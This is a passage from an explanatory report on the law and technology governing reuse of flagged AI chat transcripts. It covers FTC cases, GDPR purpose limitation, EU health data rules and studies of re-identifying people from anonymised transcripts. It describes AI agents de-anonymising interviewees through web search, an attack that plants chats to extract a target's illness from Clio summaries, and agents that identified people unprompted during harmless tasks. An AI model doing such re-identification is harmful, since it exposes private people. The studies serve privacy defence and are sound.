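Anthropic's *Consumer Health Data Privacy Policy*, which supplements its main policy for people in Washington and states with similar laws, may protect Ruth better. It allows Anthropic to use health data to investigate violations of its rules, but mentions improving its services only with data "in an aggregated form". Where the two policies conflict, it overrides the main policy, which lets Anthropic train on flagged chats even if a user has opted out. Ruth could argue that training a model on the full text of her conversation is not an aggregated use, though Anthropic could answer that training a safety classifier is part of preventing violations. Her argument seems stronger against training for the broader purpose of advancing AI safety research.

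### Enforcement by the Federal Trade Commission

The FTC has handled much of the enforcement against health apps that HIPAA does not cover. In 2023 it accused BetterHelp, an online counselling service, of promising to keep users' information private and then sharing it with Facebook, Snapchat and others for advertising. For example, BetterHelp had given Facebook the email addresses of its users and the fact that they had been in therapy, so that Facebook could show ads to similar people. The company agreed to pay $7.8 million and to stop sharing health data for advertising.

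The same year, the FTC penalised the drug discount company GoodRx under its Health Breach Notification Rule, which requires certain health apps to tell people about a breach. The FTC treats sharing data without permission as a breach. An amended version of the rule has applied since July 29, 2024, according to *ai therapy apps and your privacy* (Moen, 2026), an article from a wellness app maker. In April 2024, the FTC also acted against Cerebral, a telehealth company that had shared the data of nearly 3.2 million people with advertising platforms and others. Cerebral agreed to pay more than $7 million and to stop using health data for most advertising.

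These cases all involved data going to advertisers, which makes them weaker precedents for action against a company that trains its own safety classifier. The FTC has its strongest case when a company breaks a promise. If a privacy policy reserves the right to train on flagged chats, the FTC would have to argue that the practice is unfair, meaning that it causes substantial harm that people can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. The FTC made unfairness claims against BetterHelp, but using data to improve a suicide classifier has benefits that using it for advertising does not.

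In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to answer questions about their companion chatbots. It asked, among other things, how they use and share personal information from conversations. Regulators can use an inquiry like this to learn about practices that no privacy policy reveals, without accusing the companies of wrongdoing.

### Orders to delete models

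Deleting Ruth's transcript does not remove what a model has learned from it. The FTC has therefore required some companies to delete the models as well as the data.

In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled with Everalbum, a photo storage company that had used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete those photos and the models it had built with customers' pictures. In 2022 the company formerly called Weight Watchers agreed to destroy algorithms derived from data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without proper parental consent. A 2023 order against Ring, a home security camera company, is the closest of these cases to safety monitoring. The FTC alleged that employees and contractors had watched customers' private videos and that Ring had trained algorithms on videos without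 consent. Ring had to delete the algorithms derived from videos it had unlawfully reviewed.

A deletion order takes away what the company gained from the misuse, while a fine may become a cost of getting the data. Deletion orders also give companies a reason to track what they trained each model on. A similar order against Loris would have gone further than Crisis Text Line's request to delete the transcripts.

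The remedy works best for small, specialised models. A company could retrain a classifier without the disputed chats in days or weeks, but a general chatbot may be worth billions of dollars and have learned almost nothing from any one conversation. Courts might consider it disproportionate to destroy the whole model because of a few thousand chats, and they might also worry about people who rely on it. A company can make deletion more practical by using flagged chats only to train classifiers, not its general models. Mixing them into general models makes the harm harder to undo and gives the company an argument against deletion.

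All three companies accepted these orders in settlements, so the cases are weak evidence of what a court would impose on a company that contested its case.

### State laws and a federal proposal

Washington's My Health My Data Act, most of which took effect in March 2024, protects health data based on what it reveals, regardless of who holds it. It covers information a company infers about someone's health, including by algorithm, so a flag for suicide risk would very likely qualify. A company needs consent for a specified purpose, unless it needs the data to provide something the person has requested. Accepting general terms of use does not count as consent. Selling the data requires a separate signed authorization, which expires after a year.

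The act's definition of collecting data includes keeping and processing it. If Ruth lived in Washington, the company would therefore need a reason to keep her flag as well as a reason to create it. The act makes an exception for preventing or investigating fraud, harassment, security incidents and illegal activity. That might cover the flag about a possible threat to Peter, but suicidal thoughts are not illegal. The company would have to argue that keeping the suicide flag for years was necessary for the service Ruth asked for, or get her specific consent. Residents can sue under the state's consumer protection law, but they have to show injury to their business or property, which would be difficult for someone like Ruth.

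Since 2023, California's medical confidentiality law has treated many businesses that offer mental health apps as health care providers. The state also regulates companion chatbots under a law that took effect in January 2026. From July 2027, that law requires operators to make a secondary use of their data by reporting each year how many times they referred users to crisis services, without identifying anyone.

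With limited exceptions, Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots forbids suppliers from selling or sharing what users in the state type. A supplier can share the data with a contractor that the chatbot needs to work, but both must follow HIPAA's rules as if the supplier were a covered entity and the contractor its business associate. Suppliers also can't use the text to choose or tailor most advertisements. The law covers chatbots that a reasonable person would believe can provide therapy or help manage a mental health condition, so it may not cover a general chatbot like Ruth's. It doesn't ban suppliers from training their own models on the conversations.

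In June 2026, members of Congress proposed a ban on selling health and location data that people enter into AI systems (Ofonagoro, 2026, *US Lawmakers Seek Ban on Selling AI Chatbot Health Data*). The ban would address sales to advertisers and data brokers, but it would do little about training and research inside a company that already promises not to sell data.

### HIPAA as a model for monitoring data

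HIPAA's best feature for this purpose is that it forbids any use its rules don't allow. A company under such a rule couldn't justify a new use just by calling it safety. It would have to find the use on the list of permitted ones, get the person's permission, or persuade a board to waive consent. HIPAA's duties also apply to vendors and subcontractors that handle the data, which would be valuable when contractors read chats or another company stores them. A hospital usually can't make treatment depend on an authorization, so a patient can refuse a secondary use and still get help, a choice Ruth didn't have for most uses of her flagged chat.

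HIPAA's term "health care operations" can be nearly as broad as "safety". It covers quality improvement, staff training, business planning, customer service, some fundraising and creating de-identified records. A rule that allowed AI companies to reuse data for "safety operations" would therefore restrict very little. It would need to list narrower activities, such as responding to a person in danger, enforcing the rules against an account or measuring an existing classifier's errors. It could then set separate conditions for training new models and publishing research.

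The lack of limits on de-identified records is a more serious weakness, because conversations are such valuable training data. A hospital can remove the listed identifiers and sell what remains for advertising, customer-service software or anything else. HIPAA allows this even if patients would object to the purpose, which matters to many people as much as whether anyone can identify them. A better rule would keep some limits on use after de-identification, including a ban on identifying people, similar to those in the agreement for a limited data set.

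A committee of the US Institute of Medicine concluded in 2009 that HIPAA's Privacy Rule did not protect privacy as well as it should and, in practice, impeded important health research. It recommended relying less on individual consent for studies of existing records and more on strong security, ethical oversight and penalties for re-identifying people. That approach would suit counting suicidal conversations much better than selling transcripts, because a seller can usually wait for people to consent.

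## European data law and its test for a new purpose

Unlike HIPAA, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, covers personal data held by almost anyone. If Ruth lived in Lyon, it would protect what she wrote to a general chatbot. The GDPR lets a company use data for a new purpose if that purpose is close enough to the original one, instead of listing the permitted uses.

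### The compatibility test

The GDPR's rule of purpose limitation, in Article 5, requires the original purposes to be "specified, explicit and legitimate". Funta and Kohlenz (2026) note in an article on machine learning that the GDPR permits a change of purpose only under narrow conditions. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2019) lists three possible grounds for a new use: the person's consent, an EU or national law, or compatibility with the original purpose.

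To decide whether a new purpose is compatible, a company must weigh at least five factors under Article 6(4):

- the link between the old and new purposes
- the context in which it collected the data, including its relationship with the person
- the nature of the data, especially whether they concern health or crime
- the possible consequences for the person
- safeguards, such as encryption or replacing names with codes

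The official commentary reproduced in ISW Legal's *GDPR Recitals* links the context to what people would reasonably expect. Thomas Helbing's *Change of Purpose (Article 6(4) GDPR)*, a lawyer's guide, adds that the test gets stricter as the consequences get more serious. But the GDPR doesn't assign weights to the factors, so the company must weigh them itself, and a regulator may disagree years later.

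The EU's Court of Justice considered the test in a 2022 case about Digi, a Hungarian internet provider that had copied customers' details into a test database after a technical fault. The court accepted that testing and fixing errors could be compatible with the original purpose, because errors in the customer database could disrupt the service. But Digi could not keep the copy for longer than the testing required.

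A company can't use the test to justify reusing data that it collected unlawfully. If it relied on a person's consent to collect the data, it generally needs new consent for a new purpose. If it passes the data to another company, the recipient needs its own legal ground for using them.

The test also doesn't apply if the company declared the use from the start. OpenAI declares research and model training in its European policy. For both, it relies on "legitimate interests", a ground that lets a company process personal data without consent unless the person's interests and rights outweigh the company's interests. Users can object to processing that relies on this ground.

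A declared purpose still has to be specific. European regulators have long regarded phrases like "future research" as too vague, and Anthropic's "advance AI safety research" may be too vague as well. If so, the company would have to apply the five factors and tell people about the new purpose before reusing their data.

### Three new uses for Ruth's conversation

Suppose the company collected Ruth's conversation only to answer her and check for danger. It now wants to train a misuse classifier on the conversation, include it in a published study, or use it to improve a companion app it sells.

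| Factor | Misuse classifier | Published study | Companion app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link | Close, since the company already checks for danger | Looser | Weak |
| Context | She might expect checks, but opted out of training | She would not expect to be studied | She came for help, not to improve another product |
| Nature of the data | Suicidal thoughts and an accusation against Peter | The same | The same |
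| Consequences | Small if nobody acts on the result | Small for totals, serious for quotations | Small for her, unless the app repeats her words |
| Safeguards | Names removed, few readers, early deletion | Only totals published | Names removed |
| Likely result | Uncertain | Usually presumed compatible | Probably incompatible |

Lawyers would disagree most about the classifier. The company's lawyer could compare it to Digi's tests, since both help keep a service working properly. Ruth's lawyer could answer that Digi was repairing a database its customers depended on, while a new classifier mostly protects other people. The lawyer could also point to Ruth's opt-out, because it is hard to argue that she reasonably expected a use she had refused. The company might reply that its privacy policy disclosed an exception for flagged chats, but that reply is weak if few users read the policy.

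The test's listed factors do not obviously cover the classifier's main benefit. The "consequences" factor concerns the people whose data the company uses, not the other people whom a better classifier might save. A company can still raise that benefit because the list is not exhaustive, but the list does not specify how much weight a regulator should give it.

The companion app is an easier case. The company could argue that everyone expects software makers to improve their products. That argument is plausible if the company counts how often the chat window crashes, but not if it uses a suicidal woman's messages to make a different product more engaging.

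Peter's interests count too, because the conversation contains his personal data. The company could easily protect him by removing his name and employer before any of these uses.

Calling the police would be easier to defend than any of the three. The GDPR's official commentary treats reporting a possible crime or a threat to public security as a legitimate interest, unless the company has a binding duty of secrecy.

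### The favourable rule for research

Under Article 5, reusing data for scientific research or statistics is presumed compatible with the original purpose, provided the researchers follow the safeguards in Article 89. They must use no more personal data than they need, replace names with codes where this doesn't defeat the purpose, and use data that no longer identify anyone where such data are enough for the work.

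Lawyers disagree about whether this presumption makes the five factors unnecessary. According to PANELFIT's *Purpose compatibility*, guidance from an EU-funded research project, researchers should still take them into account. The answer could determine whether a study of flagged chats is allowed, because the context and the sensitivity of the data both weigh against reuse.

Company research can qualify, because under the GDPR's commentary research is interpreted broadly and includes privately funded work and technological development. A published study of how often chatbots confirm delusions has a good claim to the presumption, much stronger than that of an unpublished analysis of what keeps lonely users talking. The GDPR thus favours research that adds to public knowledge, whereas HIPAA's rule for quality improvement does not.

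### The stricter rule for health data

Even if a new purpose passes the compatibility test, Article 9 forbids processing sensitive data unless an exception applies. Sensitive data include data about health (including mental health), sex life, religion and political opinions. The Court of Justice has held that data count as sensitive even if they reveal such things only indirectly. Ruth's messages and the suicide flag would both very likely count as sensitive.

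Legitimate interests is not one of the exceptions. A company could therefore satisfy all five factors, show that its interests outweigh Ruth's, and still break the law by training a suicide classifier on her conversation. It could ask for her explicit consent instead.

The exception for research needs a basis in EU or national law, so its terms vary by country. German law allows research on sensitive data without consent if the researcher's interests considerably outweigh the person's. Ireland, where OpenAI's European company has its registered office, generally requires explicit consent for health research unless a committee waives it. A study of suicidal chats could therefore be lawful under one country's rules but not another's.

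A strict reading of Article 9 makes safety monitoring itself difficult. Few people in crisis would first give explicit consent to a suicide classifier. The exception for protecting someone's life applies only if the person is physically or legally unable to consent, and Ruth was able to. Companies can therefore reasonably argue that this reading would stop them from looking for users in danger, and that EU lawmakers can hardly have wanted that.

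Some courts have read the ban more narrowly. In May 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused to stop Meta from training AI on adults' public posts. It held that the ban did not apply to sensitive details about third parties in those posts until the third parties asked Meta to remove them. That reasoning suits a company that collects such details by accident among billions of posts, but it fits a suicide classifier poorly, because the company chooses the training examples for what they reveal about mental health.

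In April 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the American company behind the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million. The authority found that Luka had not properly identified a legal ground for processing users' data, and it opened a separate inquiry into how the company trained its model. Other companies that can't identify a legal ground for using chats could also be fined, but the case doesn't settle how the compatibility test applies to flagged chats.

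### The European Health Data Space

For health records, the EU has designed a different system, in which a public body decides on new uses. Regulation 2025/327 created the European Health Data Space, which will make records from hospitals, insurers, registries and others available for secondary use under common rules.

The regulation's list of qualifying purposes includes health research, public health, official statistics, teaching and improving care. Research can include developing products and training algorithms, if it is meant to benefit patients or other users of health care. The regulation prohibits using people's data to advertise, to develop harmful products such as tobacco, or to make decisions that harm them, such as refusing them insurance.

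Suppose a university wants to test software that detects suicide risk. It applies to its country's health data access body, explaining which records it needs and why. The body normally has three months to decide. If it issues a permit, the organisations that hold the records must supply them. The university receives anonymised data, or coded data if it can show that anonymised data would not be enough. It analyses the data in a secure computing environment and can take out only results that do not identify anyone. It may not try to identify the people in the data, and must publish its results within 18 months of finishing.

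People can opt out at any time without giving a reason. Countries may override this choice for certain important public purposes, but only through a law with safeguards.

The regulation entered into force on March 26, 2025. The rules on secondary use apply to most types of data from March 26, 2029, and to some others, including genetic and clinical trial data, two years later.

Data from wellness apps are on the list, so an app that Ruth downloaded to manage her mood could fall within the system, although HIPAA would usually not cover it. Her conversations with her hospital's chatbot probably would too, if they became part of her medical record. A general chatbot is harder to classify because the regulation defines a wellness app by its maker's intended use, and a company could argue that it built a general assistant. That argument gets weaker once the company adds features for discussing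 medical records. The smallest businesses are exempt unless their country decides otherwise.

### A permit compared with a company's own decision

Under the compatibility test, the company that wants to reuse Ruth's conversation judges whether it may, and outsiders usually find out only if someone complains. The permit system instead has an independent body decide beforehand and publish the permits it grants. The ban on advertising also covers anonymised data obtained through the system, whereas HIPAA doesn't restrict the use of anonymised data for advertising.

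But the permit system controls access by others much more than reuse by the company itself. A wellness app that already holds Ruth's conversation can still train its own classifier on it if the GDPR allows. Her opt-out would keep the conversation from the university but not from the company. The new system could increase the number of people who use her data, because a company that now refuses to share its chats would have to supply them.

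Permits can also take too long to get, since a company that spots a new kind of fraud can't wait three months to update its classifier. Standing permits to reuse monitoring data for urgent detection work could avoid the delay, much as an ethics board could approve a type of study once. Lawmakers would also have to require permits for a company's reuse of its own data, or the companies with the most data would avoid the requirement.

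### Logs under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires some companies to keep records but mostly leaves the reuse of those records to the GDPR. High-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, must be able to log events automatically. Their providers and the organisations that use them must generally keep any logs they control for at least six months. Providers must also collect and analyse data on how their systems perform after sale, and report serious incidents to the authorities.

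Lawmakers have postponed these duties until December 2027 for most stand-alone systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The revision otherwise keeps the law's main provisions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). A general chatbot is not high-risk merely because people like Ruth confide in it, so the logging duty may never apply to her conversation.

The act has no general rule limiting companies to using these logs for safety. But if a log contains personal data, the GDPR's purpose limitation applies. If a company keeps a log only to comply with the law, it would struggle to show a close link between that purpose and improving a product for sale.

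### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The member states agreed on their negotiating position on October 21, 2026, as the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The European Parliament should settle its own in February 2027, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). Parliament and the member states must then agree on a text, so the current rules still apply.

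The Commission wanted to specify that data are not personal for an organisation that can't reasonably identify the person, even if someone else can. An outside laboratory that received coded chats from a company might then not have had to follow the GDPR. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the member states rejected this change to the definition of personal data and instead added standards for coded data.

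The proposed definition of scientific research may matter more for monitoring data. The Commission's version covers work that applies "existing knowledge in novel ways" and allows a commercial aim. The member states' draft of June 22, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), is narrower. It requires research to be autonomous, independent and methodical, and its results to be verifiable and transparent, but companies can still carry it out.

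Both versions treat research as compatible without the five-factor test, so whether a company has to apply the test would depend on how research is defined. Training a classifier might count as research under the Commission's wording, but it would be hard to fit under the June draft's definition if the company published nothing.

Members of the Parliament are divided over the same point. According to Wyber's *What Counts as Scientific Research?* (2026), some want to confirm that developing and training AI can be research, while others want to exclude it. Science Europe's *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus*, published on November 27, argues for defining research by how people do it rather than by whether it leads to innovation. That definition would also be a better guide for chat data, because almost any use of the data could lead to a better product.

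The most heated dispute is about AI training. noyb's *AI* (2026), a statement from the privacy group led by Max Schrems, calls the member states' text "digital expropriation". The group believes the text would make nearly any use of personal data for AI lawful, including old chats. Rudl describes a less drastic change, in which companies could rely on legitimate interests but people would keep their right to object. Under the June draft, the GDPR's other principles, including purpose limitation, would also continue to apply. If the final law keeps this rule, a company would still need to show that training is compatible with the reason it collected the chats.

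Critics disagree about how regulators would use the new rules. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) warns that the combined changes would make it easier to present data reuse as AI development or research. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), which favours reform, predicts the opposite problem, that regulators will read the new exemptions as narrowly as they have read the existing law.

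The proposed exception for sensitive data is the most important part of the June draft for Ruth's conversation. It would let AI developers keep small amounts of sensitive data left in their training sets by accident, if they had tried to filter them out and removing them would take disproportionate effort. It would not cover data that people give to an AI system while using it, or sensitive data that the developer needs for its purpose. A suicide classifier trained on Ruth's messages would fall outside the exception for both reasons.

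## Re-identifying people from anonymised transcripts

Under the Common Rule, HIPAA and the GDPR, permission to reuse chats often depends on the claim that they can no longer be traced to anyone. AI companies rely on a weaker version of this claim when they show contractors conversations without usernames. Since late 2025, researchers have been testing such claims with AI models that can search the web, and have identified the people behind some supposedly anonymous transcripts within minutes.

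### What remains after the names are gone

Free text is harder to anonymise than a table because an identifying detail can appear anywhere in it, in any wording, and nobody can list all the possible forms in advance. In a hospital's billing table, names and birth dates have their own columns, so whoever prepares it for release can delete the names, reduce the birth dates to years, and count how many rows share each remaining combination of values.

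Suppose that Ruth also told the chatbot about her job. She translates manuals into Finnish for a firm that makes hearing aids. In March, Peter presented her idea as his own at a trade fair. She complained in April, and in June he got the promotion she had applied for. The company removes her account name, Peter's name, the firm's name and her phone number, which leaves the following:

| What remains | Who could recognise her from it |
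|---|---|
| The only Finnish translator at a maker of hearing aids | Anyone who searches a professional networking site |
| A trade fair in March, a complaint in April, a promotion in June | Her colleagues |
| A half-marathon she ran the weekend before | Anyone who compares the published results with the other clues |
| Messages that begin "Right, so" and contain "definately" | People she emails |

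Few people share all of these details, even though each one is common to many. In a country with 40 million workers, if one in 100,000 has a job like Ruth's, there are 400 candidates. If one in 20 of them went to that trade fair, and one in 20 of those lost a promotion in June, only one is left. This calculation treats the facts as unrelated. In reality, people who work for hearing aid makers tend to go to the same fairs, so more candidates would remain, but still not many. Peter is even easier to find because he got the promotion.

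The company could delete these details too, but a researcher studying why people turn to chatbots in despair needs the story of the stolen idea, which identifies the user.

### How much people tell chatbots

Ruth's openness is not unusual. *Trust No Bot* (2024), an early study of the public collection of chatbot conversations called WildChat, found personal details in 48% of translation requests and 16% of code-editing requests, where few people would expect them. It also describes deeply personal disclosures that tools for detecting names and numbers are not built to catch.

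Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, studied complete ChatGPT histories donated by people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. About 34.5% of 1.24 million messages contained personal information. They then removed messages in which users stated facts such as their age or gender, and used a model to infer those facts from the rest. The model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group, where 1 is perfect.

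The model was often wrong in predictable ways. It mistook half of the women for men and correctly identified no users aged 45 or over. Inferring someone's country and gender doesn't reveal their name, though it shortens the list of candidates.

### Experiments that put names to transcripts

On December 4, 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which an AI interviewer asked professionals how they use AI at work. The company had redacted some details. Each of the 125 scientists interviewed described a recent research project. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) used widely available AI models to look for publications matching those projects.

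Li found 24 transcripts that mentioned published work. The models returned a match with very high confidence for seven of them, and Li judged six correct after comparing the interviews with the publications. Some of the matched publications were theses, which have one author, so the match identified the interviewee. A match to a paper with several authors only narrowed the search to a few people. Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes.

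Some interviewees had doubted their own technical skills or criticised their collaborators. Li told Anthropic about the matches the day after the release and suggested taking the data down. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the publication of their raw transcripts, and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". It clarified the dataset's description but left the data public. However, the AI interviewer had told participants in the general workforce group that their answers "won't be personally attributed to you", which a participant could easily have taken as a promise of anonymity.

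In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tried to identify 33 of the same scientists. Like Li, they had no list of true identities to check their answers against, so they also ran a test on users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. They removed the direct identifiers and asked an AI agent to work out who the users were.

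In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) searched for all 1,250 of Anthropic's interviewees and kept only the matches that held up in repeated runs. They also built 822 synthetic interviews around real people who had answered questions publicly on Reddit, so they knew the correct identity for each one.

| Test | People tested | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, scientists | 24 | 6 | 1 match not upheld |
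| Lermen and colleagues, scientists | 33 | 9 | 2 |
| Lermen and colleagues, Hacker News | 338 | 226 | 25 |
| Wen and Li, all interviewees | 1,250 | 43 | Unknown |
| Wen and Li, synthetic interviews | 822 | 47–48% (five best set-ups) | 3–11% of confident answers (six strongest set-ups) |

In most of the remaining cases in the first three tests, the models gave no confident answer. This makes the method more dangerous, because someone who runs it on thousands of transcripts can ignore the doubtful answers and trust the rest.

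The amount of text also matters. When Lermen and colleagues tried to match people's posts across film forums on Reddit, they identified 3.1% of those who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. A user is therefore likely to be much easier to identify from a whole chat history than from one conversation.

Wrong answers can do harm too. In some of Wen and Li's tests, the right person appeared in the search results but the model gave a different answer. In 82% of these cases, it named another specific person. If someone ran Ruth's chat through such a system, it might wrongly label a translator at another firm as suicidal and hostile to a colleague.

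### What the experiments leave open

Most of the people re-identified had a public record. The scientists had published their work, the Hacker News users had linked their own profiles, and the people behind the synthetic interviews had chosen to answer strangers' questions. Even among such people, Wen and Li's models confidently and correctly named an average of 51% of professors across all set-ups but only 6% of actors, who share their credits with large casts.

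The rate across all 1,250 interviewees, 43 matches or 3.4%, is a better estimate for a mixed group. But the interviewer had asked these people about their jobs. None of these experiments used crisis conversations, which may contain less about a person's career and more about their family. Even a low rate can affect many people. At 0.1%, 1,000 of a million released chats could be traced to their users.

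The experiments also measured what a determined stranger can find. A contractor who rates hundreds of answers a day is unlikely to look for a Finnish translator. An AI agent might, since Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* that agents sometimes linked records to people during harmless tasks, without being told to identify anyone. The greatest risk to Ruth comes from people who already know part of her story, and tests with strangers are a poor measure of that risk.

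### How well software removes identifiers

Hospitals have the most experience with automated redaction. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 100 notes about children with cancer, in which trained annotators had marked 5,322 identifiers. The best language model removed 96.0% of them. TiDE, a Stanford tool built for redaction, removed 75.9%, although the researchers ran it without the list of patients' details that it normally uses.

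A model that scored 96.0% still left about 210 identifiers in 100 notes. Many of these were local, such as a hospital's initials or the name of a building, and the model caught most of them once the researchers told it to look for such details. The models also removed 414 details that the annotators had not marked, and an expert who checked 49 of these found that all were real identifiers. A tool's published accuracy can therefore be misleading if the annotators overlooked the same identifiers as the tool.

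Tools can also fail on new material. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a test in which a trained model found only 39% of the names in nursing notes from another source, while simpler dictionary tools found 97%. In *REDACT* (2026), a benchmark covering 25 languages, the best detector scored 0.636 out of 1, and rule-based tools were weakest on highly sensitive and indirectly worded details. A company with users worldwide shouldn't assume that a tool tested on English hospital notes will work on their chats.

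Some tools replace real names with invented ones, so that a reader can't tell which names are real. This also makes the result harder to check, because a name the tool missed is harder to spot among realistic substitutes than among redaction marks (*TIDE 2.0*, 2026).

Even perfect removal of names would not prevent re-identification. Wen and Li masked the named entities in 143 synthetic interviews whose subjects at least one model had already identified. The models' average success rate fell only from 75.1% to 62.0%, and at least one model still identified the person in 85.3% of the interviews. Replacing identifying facts with plausible false ones worked better, cutting the average to 34.2%, but some models detected the contradictions and treated them as transcription errors.

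Rewriting transcripts more thoroughly helps prevent re-identification but removes some useful information. In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, Li, Wen and Li (2026) took 53 of Anthropic's real interviews that they had matched to a person or a small group. They anonymised the interviews in several ways, tried to re-identify the interviewees again with three AI models, and measured how much useful information remained.

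| Treatment | Still identified, out of 53 | Useful information kept |
|---|---|---|
| Standard redaction of names and similar details | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| One simple request to a model to anonymise the text | 11–18 | 87.0% |
| Repeated rewriting to hide eight fixed attributes, such as age and job | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| Rewriting aimed at the clues a web search could use | 0–7 | 72–76% |

The last method is the most promising because it protects people better than the fixed list and keeps more of the content. But it still removes about a quarter of what a researcher might want, and Li and colleagues don't claim that it would stop future models from re-identifying people.

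### Publishing groups instead of people

A company can avoid releasing individual transcripts by publishing only summaries of groups above a minimum size, as Anthropic does with Clio. How well this protects people depends on how the company writes the summaries. In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) planted fake email addresses and other traceable strings in 3,000 synthetic conversations. When the summaries quoted examples, 50 of the 52 groups that contained planted strings leaked at least one.

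Requiring at least 25 conversations per group and redacting the summaries stopped all the measured leaks, but cut the number of published groups from 54 to 32. The redaction tool was set up to recognise the planted strings, which made this test easier than finding a detail like Ruth's half-marathon.

A minimum group size also assumes that the others in the group are real people with their own chats. *CLIOPATRA* tested a local copy of Clio with invented medical chats and showed that an outsider who plants conversations can sometimes learn a target's illness from the published summary. The attack became much less effective as the number of chats grew. With Claude models and 100,000 chats, it succeeded for about 2% of targets.

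### Differential privacy

Differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on how much a published result can reveal about any one person. The publisher adds randomness, so that the result would be nearly as likely if that person's data were missing. Formally, a method M satisfies the definition if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data, and any set of possible results S,

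P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S].

The publisher chooses ε (epsilon), and a smaller value gives stronger privacy. Many practical versions also allow a tiny probability that the limit fails.

Suppose a company publishes how many people at Ruth's firm had a chat flagged for suicide risk. The true number is 12, including Ruth. A colleague who knows everyone else's status could work out Ruth's from the exact number. With ε set to 0.5, the company adds random noise with an average size of 2 and might publish 10 or 15. Any published number is then at most 1.65 times as likely with Ruth's flag as without it. If the colleague had thought there was an even chance that Ruth was flagged, the published number could raise that estimate to at most 62%.

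The noise added by differential privacy makes a count of 12 almost useless but hardly affects a count of 12,000, so the method suits national statistics much better than rare events. Each further release about the same people weakens their protection. Two counts with an ε of 0.5 each have a combined ε of 1.

The protection that differential privacy gives depends heavily on ε. When ε is 10, the limiting factor is about 22,000, and the colleague's estimate could in theory rise above 99.99%. A company that advertises differential privacy without stating its ε therefore tells users very little about how well they are protected.

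*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), by Google researchers, describes a system for summarising chats that groups conversations and selects keywords with differential privacy, so its protection doesn't depend on a model spotting every private detail. Google has since used the system to study what its users ask image generators to make, according to *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026).

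The method works much less well on individual transcripts. Li and colleagues also tried differentially private rewriting, which replaces words at random. At the strictest setting, the models identified none of the 53 interviewees, but the rewriting also removed all the useful information.

### Synthetic transcripts

A company could instead train a model on real chats and share invented chats that the model writes. These don't belong to any real user, but the model may memorise an unusual phrase of Ruth's and repeat it. Training the model with differential privacy limits this risk, and *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) recommends this approach for the best quality when there is enough private data and computing power.

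Differential privacy can also destroy much of what makes the data valuable. *ContinuousBench* (Liu, Rosenblatt and colleagues, 2026) used texts about fictional creatures, in which each tested fact appeared in about 200 records. A model that learned from ordinary synthetic copies answered 92.5% of the questions correctly. With differentially private copies, the figure was 13.7% at an ε of 100 and 3.9% at an ε of 10. The private copies still resembled the originals in style and subject.

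This result is discouraging for anyone who wants to learn new facts from private records. It may matter less for a suicide classifier, which needs to learn how despairing people write rather than specific facts such as the date of a trade fair. A company could test this by training one classifier on real chats and another on private synthetic ones, then comparing their errors on the same set of real conversations.

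### Controlled access and contracts

Some research needs the real words of the transcripts. Approved researchers can read them in a controlled environment like Crisis Text Line's, where the data's owner can log what they do and block web searches. These controls reduce the risk of re-identification but don't remove it. Even without search, three of the models that Wen and Li tested named 15% to 28% of the people in the synthetic interviews, using what they had learned in training.

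The main drawback of restricting access to the data is the staff time it takes, as Crisis Text Line found. It also makes the results harder for other researchers to check. Wen and Li have accepted this drawback for their synthetic interviews, which they have not released, and are designing a service that would let others run tests on the interviews under supervision.

A contract can forbid re-identification, as the agreement for HIPAA's limited data sets does. This deters a university that would lose its access and its reputation. But the owner of the data would rarely discover a breach, because a researcher can read a transcript at work and look the person up at home. The contract also does not bind someone who steals the data. A contract works best inside a controlled environment, where the access logs can provide evidence.

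AI companies can also tell their models not to identify people. In Wen and Li's test, such an instruction reduced the average success rate at identifying people from 75.1% to 21.6%, more than any change to the text did. But some models mostly ignored the instruction, and anyone can run an openly available model without it.

### Why a release can't be undone

In August 2006, AOL published the searches of about 650,000 users, with numbers in place of their names. It withdrew the file within days, but other people had already made copies that it could not delete. The New York Times identified one of the users, a widow in Georgia, from her searches.

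A dataset that is safe when it is released can become unsafe later, as more information about the people in it is published. Some of the scientists in Anthropic's collection described work they had not yet published, and Li points out that they will become easier to identify when their papers appear. Ruth, who might be hard to find today, could be easy to find next year if her firm lists its staff on its website.

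Models are also getting better at re-identification. GPT-4.1 Mini, from April 2025, identified 42.0% of the people in the 143 unmasked synthetic interviews using web search. GPT-5.6 Terra, from July 2026, identified 95.1% at its highest reasoning setting. The two models differ in more than age, but anyone who had tested those interviews only with the older one would have badly underestimated the risk.

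A company that calls a chat anonymous in 2026 and keeps it for five years, as Anthropic may do if the user allows training, is predicting that the models of 2031 won't be able to identify anyone from it. No test can confirm that today. The company can retest its chats each year with the newest models and remove any that are no longer anonymous, but only if it has kept every copy under its own control.

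## The 30-day retention rule and storage held by the customer

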